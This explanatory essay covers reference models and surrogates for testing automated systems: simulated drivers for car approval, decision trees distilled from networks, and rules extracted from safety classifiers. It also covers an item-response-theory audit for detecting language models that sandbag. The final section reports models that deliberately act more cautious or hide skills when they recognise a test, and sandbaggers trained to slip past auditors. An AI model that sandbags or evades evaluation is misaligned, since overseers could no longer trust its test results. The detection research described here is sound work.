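Everyday traffic rarely tests the limits of a driver's ability. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) evaluated both simulated drivers on 38 near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' ordinary driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. If the driver had not responded at all, 24 of the 38 near-crashes would have been crashes.

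The fixed-delay model crashed in three of the 38 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, typically by half a second. In the three crashes the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model's delay stays the same however fast the other car approaches. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of those it braked more than two seconds earlier. Once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

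Including only volunteers who had avoided a crash probably biased the comparison only slightly in their favour, because just 3 of the 685 events that the researchers started from were crashes. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that they were more careful than average. A model of a careful driver should, if anything, have braked earlier than they did.

A simulated driver that brakes too late makes the test too lenient. The reference crashes in those three situations, so an automated car that also crashes there does not fail the test, even though an ordinary person avoided the crash. This is a false agreement, caused by a badly chosen delay and not by anything the two systems have in common. But a simulated driver that brakes too early can make the test too strict. It may avoid a crash only because it slowed down for a harmless wobble a few seconds earlier,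 and the regulation would then require every automated car to avoid that crash.

Some of the error can come from how the situation is described. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares recorded events with simplified versions defined by a few parameters, and finds that the simplification can change how the regulation's model drivers perform. The worked example simplifies in this way by assuming a constant sideways speed.

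A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences between careful drivers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would avoid a given collision, and calling the collision preventable if that probability is above a threshold. This would suit borderline cases like the 20 m cut-in better, although someone would still have to choose the threshold.

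### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, built a reference driver for its own tests called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) describes it as a driver who never gets distracted or tired. No human is like that, so NIEON sets a higher bar than an average driver would. The Robot Report explains that NIEON's response time is measured from the moment the other road user does something surprising, and varies with how the situation develops. This avoids the weakness that Olleja and colleagues found in the fixed-delay model, and they recommend considering the approach for future benchmarks.

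*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports how Waymo's system and NIEON handled reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, over a ten-year period. In each simulation, someone else did something dangerous and the system under test had to respond.

| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
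| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system must have prevented at least two collisions that NIEON did not. The risk of serious injury was also lower with Waymo's system than with NIEON in every simulated event. Measuring injury risk gives more information from 16 cases than counting crashes, because it distinguishes a collision at 10 km/h from one at 60 km/h.

Sixteen is still a small number, and the same company built the car, the reference and the test. Waymo first announced the comparison in 2022, so it probably describes software that is several years old. The test also covers only part of safe driving. According to Waymo, NIEON copies the automated car's behaviour until the conflict begins, so the two differ only in how they respond after that. If Waymo's car tended to drive too fast towards junctions, NIEON would arrive at the same speed and the comparison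 would not reveal the problem.

Waymo's record on the road comes closer to ground truth. Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. This figure also reflects the conflicts that the cars never got into. But the baseline is actual human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, and the data took years to collect. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 test cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they are safer than people. Manufacturers need a safety assessment before they put a car on the road, and simulations with a reference driver can provide one in seconds.

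### Why so simple a model can set the standard

The reference driver handles three situations on roads with no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. It only has to brake, so a handful of numbers is nearly enough to define it.

The outcome is also physical, and a tester can tell whether two cars touched without a second opinion. Most of what a language model writes has no such outcome. Some actions of AI agents come closer, such as deleting a file that the user had asked to keep.

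Finally, governments agreed on the standard before anyone tested a car against it. Researchers dispute whether the two models drive like a competent and careful human, but not whether an automated car should do at least as well as one. Because the standard describes a human driver, recordings of human drivers can show that a model is wrong, as those of the 38 near-crashes did. A reference model for a chatbot's medical advice would need a similar agreement on whose advice counts as competent and careful, and then recorded cases to check the model against.

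### Beyond the three situations

The reference driver covers only its three situations, so it can't be used to judge how a vehicle responds to a child running into a city street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Even on a motorway, it covers only part of what drivers do. Olleja and colleagues had to leave out near-crashes in which the human steered away, because neither model can steer.

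Regulators have since turned to this wider range of situations. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that they take effect in January 2027. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical regulation together, according to *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026). The main duties The Straits Times lists are rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording. These mostly concern how a manufacturer finds and handles risks, and they can apply to situations nobody has modelled. But an auditor reviewing a company's safety process has to use far more judgement than an engineer running a cut-in simulation.

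An automated car can also be safe while driving quite unlike the reference. It may change lanes where the simulated driver brakes, or brake later because its sensors react faster. Mattas and colleagues therefore argue that regulations should set the performance a car must reach, not how it drives. Olleja and colleagues would also compare timing, so that a car generally reacts neither later nor earlier than the reference. Their reason is that a car that brakes for no visible cause annoys its passengers and may endanger the traffic behind it. But a timing rule would also flag many cars that are driving safely. Adding a following car to the simulation and checking whether the two collide would test directly for the danger to traffic behind.

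## Decision trees distilled from neural networks

The simulated drivers came from a standard that governments had agreed on. Where no such standard exists, a tester can try to build a readable reference from the target itself. The usual choice is a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests that ends in a decision. A lender's tree might check whether an applicant earns more than $40,000, and then whether they have missed a payment. A person can follow a small tree by hand, and software can check every path through it.

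The tester first runs the neural network on many inputs and records its outputs. The tester then fits a decision tree to those outputs, whether or not they are correct. Finally, the tester measures the tree's fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network on fresh inputs.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an early general method. Ordinary tree-building runs short of data, because every split divides the examples and the lowest splits depend on only a few of them. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and running the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split.

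TREPAN next expands whichever part of the tree has the largest value of

share of inputs that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

A branch that receives 30% of inputs at 80% fidelity scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before a branch that receives 5% of inputs at 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025. A split can test several conditions at once, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present. In the experiments, trees stopped growing at 15 internal nodes (the points where a tree branches), or earlier if each remaining branch almost certainly contained inputs from only one class.

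Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, and on all four its trees were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the correct answers. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for a standard method's tree.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity | Internal nodes | Flag precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
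| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 27% | 10% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 40% | 60% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 32% | 42% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 33% | 17% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others because each task has only two possible answers. On heart disease, the tree and the network disagree about 5.9% of patients, and in each case exactly one of them is right. The network is 2.7 points more accurate, so the disagreements must consist of 4.3% of patients where the network is right and 1.6% where the tree is. Only 27% of the disagreements are network errors. The network is wrong about 15.5% of all patients, so comparing it with the tree reveals about a tenth of its errors.

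### Inherited faults

These detection rates are low because the tree learned to copy the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. When the two disagree, the tree has failed to copy the network on that input, and this reveals a fault in the network only if the tree happens to give the correct answer.

The more closely a tree imitates a network, the fewer of the network's errors it can expose. A comparison exposes an error only when the two models disagree, so the share of errors detected can't exceed the disagreement rate divided by the network's error rate. A tree with 99% fidelity to the heart-disease network could expose at most 6% of the network's errors.

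Some current methods assume that the tree is wrong when it disagrees with the model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) distils a tree from a language model that supervises another system. When the model contradicts one of the tree's rules, the algorithm splits the rule to fit the new answer. If the model keeps contradicting a path through the tree, the algorithm stops using that path and sends those cases to the model. This is sensible if the goal is a copy that takes less compute to run, but it trains the tree to repeat any mistake the model makes consistently.

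### VIPER and formal proofs

Copying a controller, which chooses one action after another, is harder than copying a classifier. A tree that learns only from the network's games never sees the positions that its own mistakes lead to. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) addresses this with an algorithm called VIPER. In each round, the tree plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each position, and VIPER adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

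VIPER also gives more weight to positions where a wrong move would lose more reward. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the reason with an artificial example. One policy differs from the expert at only one step and scores zero, while another differs almost everywhere and scores within one point of the maximum.

Their main results were:

| Task | Tree size | Score | Property checked |
|---|---|---|---|
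| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 out of 21 | How far the input can shift before the chosen move changes, at five positions |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | 250 out of 250 | The player never loses |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 out of 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten time steps, under simplified physics |

In simplified Pong, the player has to keep a ball from getting past a paddle. Bastani and colleagues wrote the game's physics and the tree as one logical formula and used a program called Z3 to search for a way to lose. Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wobbled back and forth and could miss. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the problem, and Z3 then proved that the player never loses from any permitted starting position.

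The fault was in the tree, because the original network did not lose in that situation. Bastani and colleagues note in a footnote that they cannot know whether the network has other weaknesses. This matters little for their purpose, because they propose replacing the network with the tree, but someone who intends to keep the network has learned much less.

Proofs about trees are also far quicker. Checking how far the input can shift took under three seconds per position for the Pong tree. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

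But a tree that software can check may still be too big for a person to check. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees by hand. *ORCAID* (2026) presents a newer method for extracting rules from controllers. It used six language models to rate how readable the rules were and left a survey of people for future work.

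### How much of a proof carries over

Suppose software proves that a tree never takes an unsafe action, and consider any input on which the network does take one. Either the tree is unsafe there too, or the two systems behave differently. Adding up both kinds of input gives:

target's violation rate ≤ surrogate's violation rate + disagreement rate

If the surrogate is perfectly safe and has 95% fidelity, the target can fail on at most 5% of inputs, which still allows up to 50,000 failures in a million conversations.

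The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution on which the tester measured fidelity. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) defines the error of a learned model as the probability that it differs from the original under a given distribution. People trying to make a chatbot misbehave choose their prompts differently from ordinary users, so they may find most of the 5% of inputs on which the two models differ.

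Higher fidelity tightens the bound, but demonstrating it takes many samples. To be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 fresh inputs with no disagreements. The tester could instead check the target's outputs on those inputs for violations. If the surrogate never violates the property, every violation by the target is also a disagreement, so counting violations gives a bound at least as tight. For properties that a tester can check one output at a time, proving the surrogate safe therefore adds nothing to the statistical guarantee.

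The surrogate can still help find failures. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) searches a simple model of a network for inputs where a small change flips the decision, then tests each one on the network itself, so it doesn't rely on the surrogate's verdict. If the network's decision also flips, the fault is real. Otherwise, the input becomes a training example for improving the surrogate.

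Fidelity per step can be misleading for a system that acts many times in a row. If a tree and a network have an independent 5% chance of differing at each step, the chance that they match throughout a 250-step game is about 3 in a million. The bound is then useless unless the tester measures agreement over whole games.

When the property is a number, such as the distance between two vehicles, a surrogate can be useful without matching the target exactly. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) uses surrogates whose predictions are, with high probability, within a known margin of the true value. If the surrogate always predicts at least 3 metres of clearance and the margin is 1 metre, then the real system keeps at least 2 metres with high probability.

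A proof about one model transfers completely to another only if the two behave identically. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that compiles a model made of many decision trees into a single tree with identical behaviour. Even for these models, the search takes a great deal of computation, and no comparable method exists for large language models.

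### Anchors and the cost of precision

A tree makes a prediction for every input but doesn't indicate where its predictions are unreliable. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) instead uses rules, called anchors, that each cover only some inputs, on which the model's output is almost always the same. For one sentence given to a film-review classifier, the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". When both words are present, the model nearly always classifies the review as positive, and when either is missing, the rule makes no prediction.

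The algorithm starts with an empty rule that covers everything and adds conditions until the rule predicts the model's output at least 95% of the time. Among the rules that reach this precision, it picks the one with the widest coverage. Each added condition can only shrink the coverage, so a rule that lists every detail of one input is perfectly precise but nearly useless, because it applies only to that input.

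Ribeiro and colleagues tested three kinds of model on data about incomes, re-arrests and loans. The anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of cases. Choosing anchors that overlap little increases their combined coverage a lot. For one of the re-arrest models, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten chosen this way covered about half.

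Twenty-six students also tried to predict what the models would do, and could answer "I don't know". For the income model, students who had seen no explanation made a prediction in 80% of cases and were right in 55% of those. After seeing one anchor, they made a prediction in only 43% of cases but were right every time. After seeing a second, they made a prediction in 62% of cases and were right in 87% of those.

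Ribeiro and colleagues warn that rare outputs, and inputs close to the boundary between two decisions, may need very specific anchor rules, which cover few inputs. These are the cases where a safety tester would most like an answer. One borderline prediction about a man's income needed nine conditions, including his country, age, marital status and occupation.

### Rules for safety classifiers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied similar methods to language models that sort text into a few categories. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) studies Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two models that screen text for harmful content. A language model proposes reasons for and against each decision, and the method keeps those that match the words that influenced the classifier. It then merges similar reasons into general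 rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y". In one case, the classifier had wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish, and the explanation was that the question mentioned cutting off heads, despite the cooking context.

Fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across seven datasets. The highest figures, 97% and 98%, were on HarmBench. All of HarmBench's prompts are harmful, so a rule that labels every prompt harmful would also agree with a good classifier nearly every time. XSTest is a harder test because it includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of its prompts and Llama Guard on 60%.

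Low fidelity can make a surrogate more useful for finding errors. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian 83% of the time and were only one percentage point less accurate. By the same arithmetic as for TREPAN, Granite Guardian was wrong in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed.

The two can also disagree on unusual inputs. When Gajcin and colleagues surrounded 100 prompts from that dataset with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. Because the rules did not share this weakness, comparing the two on such prompts could have exposed it.

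But the rules did little to help people predict the classifier. Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues read one of two sets of rules and guessed the classifier's decision on ten prompts. Those with the new rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those with rules from an older word-based method and 50% for random guessing.

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated a classifier's internal activity into words from its own vocabulary, chose up to 16 of these words, and gave each a weight for or against a decision. A word can be active without appearing in the text. For example, "hate" was active in a comment that contained "dark" and "shameless". Across six yes-or-no tasks, the method reproduced an average of 76.7% of the classifiers' decisions with one word and 88.8% with 16. It reproduced 90.5% of decisions for toxic comments and 75% for sarcasm. On a hate-speech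 task with three categories, it reproduced only 66%, compared with 48% for always choosing the most common category.

The experiment also measured how many of the classifiers' mistakes the rules inherited, which was 66% of the 281 in the test set. Adjusting the weights to fit the correct answers only reduced this to 64%, perhaps because the 16 words had still been chosen to match the classifier. For toxic comments, the published figures imply that comparing the rules with the classifier would expose 29% of its errors.

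A readable rule may also depend on an opaque model to apply it. *SemTree* (2026) builds trees from plain-language questions that a language model answers about each case. When a second model answered the questions in a tree built for another model, it scored 47.9, compared with 68.2 when it decided each case directly. The tree needs rebuilding whenever the model that answers its questions changes.

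All these surrogates copy a choice among a few categories. To apply them to a frontier model's open-ended replies, a tester would first have to reduce each reply to a label such as "complied" or "refused". The classifiers that Gao and colleagues distilled for their main results also had only 0.8 billion parameters each.

### Rudin's objection and the replies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects this approach. Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and the user may not know which. The user also has two models to debug instead of one. Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start. In one example, three short rules based on age and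 past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs closely and still rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a system that doesn't take race as an input.

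Several philosophers have replied that useful models are often inaccurate. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) points out that scientists deliberately distort models to simplify them, and argues for separating legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an explanation's value depends on knowing where it departs from the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that approximate explanations can still help doctors understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it.

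These replies work better for a doctor, who may benefit from an explanation that is usually right, than for a safety tester, who is looking for the exceptions. But a tester with access to the target can check a surrogate's explanation against it, which a defendant facing a COMPAS score cannot do. If a rule uses race, the tester can change only the race in the input and see whether the output changes. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check by deleting the words that their rules identified as important. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did.

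Rudin's advice to replace black-box models with readable ones suits narrow decisions such as bail or spam filtering, where a small readable model may be nearly as accurate. VIPER follows this advice by replacing the network with a decision tree. No readable model can replace a general-purpose chatbot, so a surrogate for one will always capture only part of its behaviour.

Even a faithful surrogate wouldn't show whether the target's rules are good. Oh and Jin (2026) similarly argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that, in science, a faithful explanation of a reliable model still doesn't establish how the world works. Rules extracted from Llama Guard describe what the model classifies as harmful, but a person has to decide whether those classifications are right.

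## A statistical model of 192 language models that flags sandbagging

A surrogate can also summarise many models at once, whereas a distilled tree copies a single network. It predicts how a model of a given kind would answer each prompt, and a tester then looks for a model whose answers don't fit the predictions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) built such a surrogate from the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

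One use of the statistical model is to detect *sandbagging*, which means deliberately behaving differently in a test. The word usually refers to hiding a skill, but on a safety benchmark a model might instead act more cautiously than usual and earn a score it doesn't deserve. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the test.

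### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for human exams. A plain score treats every question alike. Item response theory instead gives each test-taker an ability θ, and gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the test-taker passes the question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In this study the test-takers are language models and the questions are prompts. A model passes a harmful prompt by refusing it, so "ability" means little more than strictness. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of refusing.

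Suppose four harmful prompts all have a discrimination of 1. The formula gives these chances of refusal:

| Prompt | Difficulty | Model with ability 0 | Stricter model with ability 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 88% | 98% |
| B | −1 | 73% | 94% |
| C | 1 | 27% | 67% |
| D | 2 | 12% | 43% |

A prompt's discrimination measures how sharply it separates strict models from lenient ones. If prompt B had a discrimination of 2, the model with ability 0 would refuse it 88% of the time instead of 73%, and a lenient model with ability −2 would refuse it 12% of the time instead of 27%.

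Software finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain all the answers together, so a prompt counts as difficult because few models refuse it. The ability estimates can separate models with nearly identical scores. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same formula to a benchmark on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, and the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

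Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer from each available model to each of 5,255 prompts. They fitted the formula to each benchmark separately because the benchmarks do not all measure the same thing. Models that scored well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. How strictly a model refused was almost uncorrelated with how truthful it was. Ai2, an American research institute, found a similar split within a single benchmark, where the harmful prompts mostly measured safety and the harmless ones were more closely tied to general reasoning.

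A group of 192 test-takers is small for this kind of statistics, since human exams often have thousands. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the estimates by splitting the models in half and fitting each half separately. The 25 HarmBench prompts that seemed most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 76%. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when the group of models is small or unevenly spread.

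### Person-fit

To test their audits, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made ordinary models sandbag on 196 HarmBench prompts by telling them that this was an evaluation and that they should behave with maximum caution. They used a plain version of this instruction, one with a persona and one that offered an incentive. They also varied its scope. In *uniform* runs it applied to every prompt, in *targeted* runs only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and in *triggered* runs only to prompts containing a particular phrase.

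Their first audit, *person-fit*, looks for an improbable pattern of passes and failures. Suppose two models each refuse two of the four prompts in the example. One refuses A and B, which most models refuse, and the other refuses C and D, which most models answer. They have the same score and the same estimated ability of 0. But a model of ability 0 would refuse exactly A and B 41% of the time, and exactly C and D only 0.1% of the time.

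The usual measure of this oddness is a statistic called l_z:

l_z = (L − expected value of L) / standard deviation of L

L is the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers, given its estimated ability. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern of answers is improbable. In the example, the model that refuses A and B has an l_z of 0.9, and the one that refuses C and D has an l_z of −4.5.

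Examiners use person-fit statistics to look for fraud, and researchers use them to find unusual respondents. In *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017) applied one to a questionnaire completed by 394 patients. The statistic flagged 18 people with atypical answers whom ordinary checks on total scores had missed. Felt and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to look more closely at someone's answers, not as proof that anything is wrong.

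Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calculated l_z for 171 models without the instruction and set the cutoff at −0.87, the value that 10% of them fell below, so the false-positive rate was 10% by design. The standard normal distribution would have given the wrong cutoff, since it puts 19% of models below −0.87. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that l_z varies less than this distribution predicts when the tester has to estimate the test-taker's ability.

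The audit did not use the model's ordinary answers for comparison. It flagged these runs:

| Scope of the instruction | Plain wording | Persona | Incentive | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted (one category of harm) | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Triggered (prompts with a phrase) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Uniform (every prompt) | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

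These are small samples. With 28 of 31 targeted runs flagged, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 97%.

Selective sandbagging stands out because the model refuses difficult prompts in one category while still answering easier ones elsewhere. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere just looks stricter, like the one with ability 1.7 in the first table. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* describes a related weakness in surveys of people, where l_z is most sensitive to random answers and less sensitive to someone giving the same answer throughout.

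The incentive wording made uniform sandbagging easier to detect and targeted sandbagging slightly harder. Models may have followed that wording on only some prompts, which would make a uniform run look erratic and a targeted run look more normal. With about ten runs of each kind, the differences could also be partly due to chance.

### Shift from an earlier ability estimate

A tester who has an earlier estimate of the model's ability can compare a new estimate with it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 prompts and flagged a run if the estimate changed by more than the smallest difference detectable with 40 prompts at that level of ability.

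A few prompts can therefore be enough if the tester chooses them well. A prompt's information about ability is a²P(1 − P), so a prompt that the model refuses half the time gives more than twice as much information as one it refuses 88% of the time. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each prompt based on the answers so far, about ten prompts predicted the full HarmBench score with less error than ten random ones.

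Uniform sandbagging raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, this would raise a 50% chance of refusal to 84%. The audit flagged 84% of uniform runs, including every run with the plain or persona wording that person-fit had missed. Selective sandbagging raised the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35, because most of the model's answers stayed the same. Together, the two audits caught 94% to 97% of runs in every scope. They also raise at least as many false alarms as person-fit alone, so their combined false-positive rate is at least 10%.

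The ability audit works only if the model was behaving normally when the tester made the earlier estimate. This was true in the experiment, where the earlier answers came from the same model without the instruction. Outside an experiment, the earlier estimate would usually come from another test. If the model recognised that test too and was equally cautious, its estimated ability would not change and the audit would find nothing. A large shift could also have an innocent cause, such as an announced update that made the model stricter.

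### Comparison with stored responses

A tester who has kept a model's earlier answers can compare them with its new answers, prompt by prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the stored answers a *response fingerprint*. They used fingerprints to check whether an online service was still running the model it claimed, which customers cannot otherwise see.

Ability alone usually distinguishes two models. Of the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models, a 40-prompt test could separate all but 41 on at least one benchmark. The two models in each of those 41 pairs still differed on a median of 1,052 individual prompts, so comparing stored answers could distinguish them.

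Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then collected new answers to 500 prompts from each of 16 services and matched them to the stored answers. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two services had different names but appeared to be running the same model. Their answers differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of prompts, less often than either service's answers changed between two runs.

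A fingerprint needs a margin for this ordinary variation, and the margin depends on how the benchmark scores answers. On a benchmark scored by a trained classifier, a service's pass-or-fail results typically changed on 2.8% of prompts from one run to the next. On TruthfulQA, where a program scores how closely an answer resembles reference answers, the figure was 25%. With that much noise, a tester could easily mistake an unchanged model for a new one or fail to notice a replacement.

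Like the ability audit, fingerprints depend on an honest record. They can show that a model still behaves as it did when the tester stored its answers, but not that those answers reflected how it treats real users.

### How many flags are real

If sandbagging is rare, a 10% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a tester audits 10,000 runs and sandbagging occurs in 1% of them. With a detection rate of 90%, person-fit flags 90 of the 100 sandbagging runs. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

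| Share of runs with sandbagging | Detection rate | Flags that are real | Sandbagging among unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% (targeted) | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 35% (uniform) | 3% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 90% (targeted) | 50% | 1.2% |

A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence against the targeted kind of sandbagging in the experiment, but says little about the uniform kind.

Repeating the audit would not remove many of the false alarms. The 10% are ordinary models whose answers happen to fit the formula badly, and at the researchers' settings, a second run would produce mostly the same answers. A stricter cutoff would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more sandbagging. If the false-positive rate fell to 1% and the detection rate stayed at 90%, nearly half of the flags would be real. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many genuine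 models an auditor is willing to re-examine.

Nobody knows how common sandbagging on safety tests is, so the 1% figure is only an illustration. The evidence is mixed even for models that recognise tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark on being in a test.

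### Sandbaggers trained to avoid detection

The sandbagging models in this study were following a short instruction, and none was trying to look normal. A model prompted to sandbag may also leave traces that one trained to do so would not. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to do badly on multiple-choice tests favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones.

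Sandbagging can be much harder to detect, as an earlier experiment at the same institute shows. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which would hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models. The auditors could compare the five models with a weaker reference model that they knew to be benign. When they did no training on the five models, they classified only one correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models.

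The sandbaggers that had learned to imitate a real weaker model's answers were harder to detect. They would probably be hard to detect with person-fit too, since a real model's answers usually form an ordinary pattern. On a safety benchmark, the equivalent would be to imitate a stricter model. However, Taylor and colleagues did not try person-fit, and their sandbaggers hid skills rather than a willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers also note that a model trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than one that decides for itself when to sandbag, because the second might reveal its reasoning.

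In the same game, training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. But the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. Person-fit doesn't require that access, because it uses only the model's answers.

### Errors by the judges

Most of the pass-or-fail verdicts come from other software, including language models acting as judges. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared several such judges on 467 answers to harmful requests, and three agreed with a fourth on only 85% to 91% of the answers. Replacing the judge changed the system's overall compliance rate by less than one percentage point, since errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in a total. Person-fit also depends on which prompts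 a model passed, so the errors don't cancel out there.

If a judge makes the same mistake for every model, the mistake becomes part of the prompt's estimated difficulty and does little harm. Misreading one model's style of answering is a bigger problem. For example, the judge might count an evasive but helpful reply to a difficult prompt as a refusal, which would make an honest model's pattern of results seem improbable.

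HarmBench, the benchmark used for the sandbagging audits, may have a problem of this kind. It was the only one of the eight benchmarks where the formula fitted better when it gave every model a minimum chance of passing, however low its ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest a lenient judge could be the reason.

### A norm taken from existing models

The formula describes how models behave and doesn't establish how they should behave. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise describe their own estimates as summaries of "safety-aligned behavior rather than correctness against a ground truth".

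If most models answer a dangerous request, the formula gives the request a high difficulty, so another model that answers it looks normal. If every model answers it, the request is dropped from the test, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which all the models got the same result. Such prompts provide no information about how models differ, so removing them is reasonable for a statistical fit, but it also removes any failure that all the models share, which is the most complete form of false agreement.

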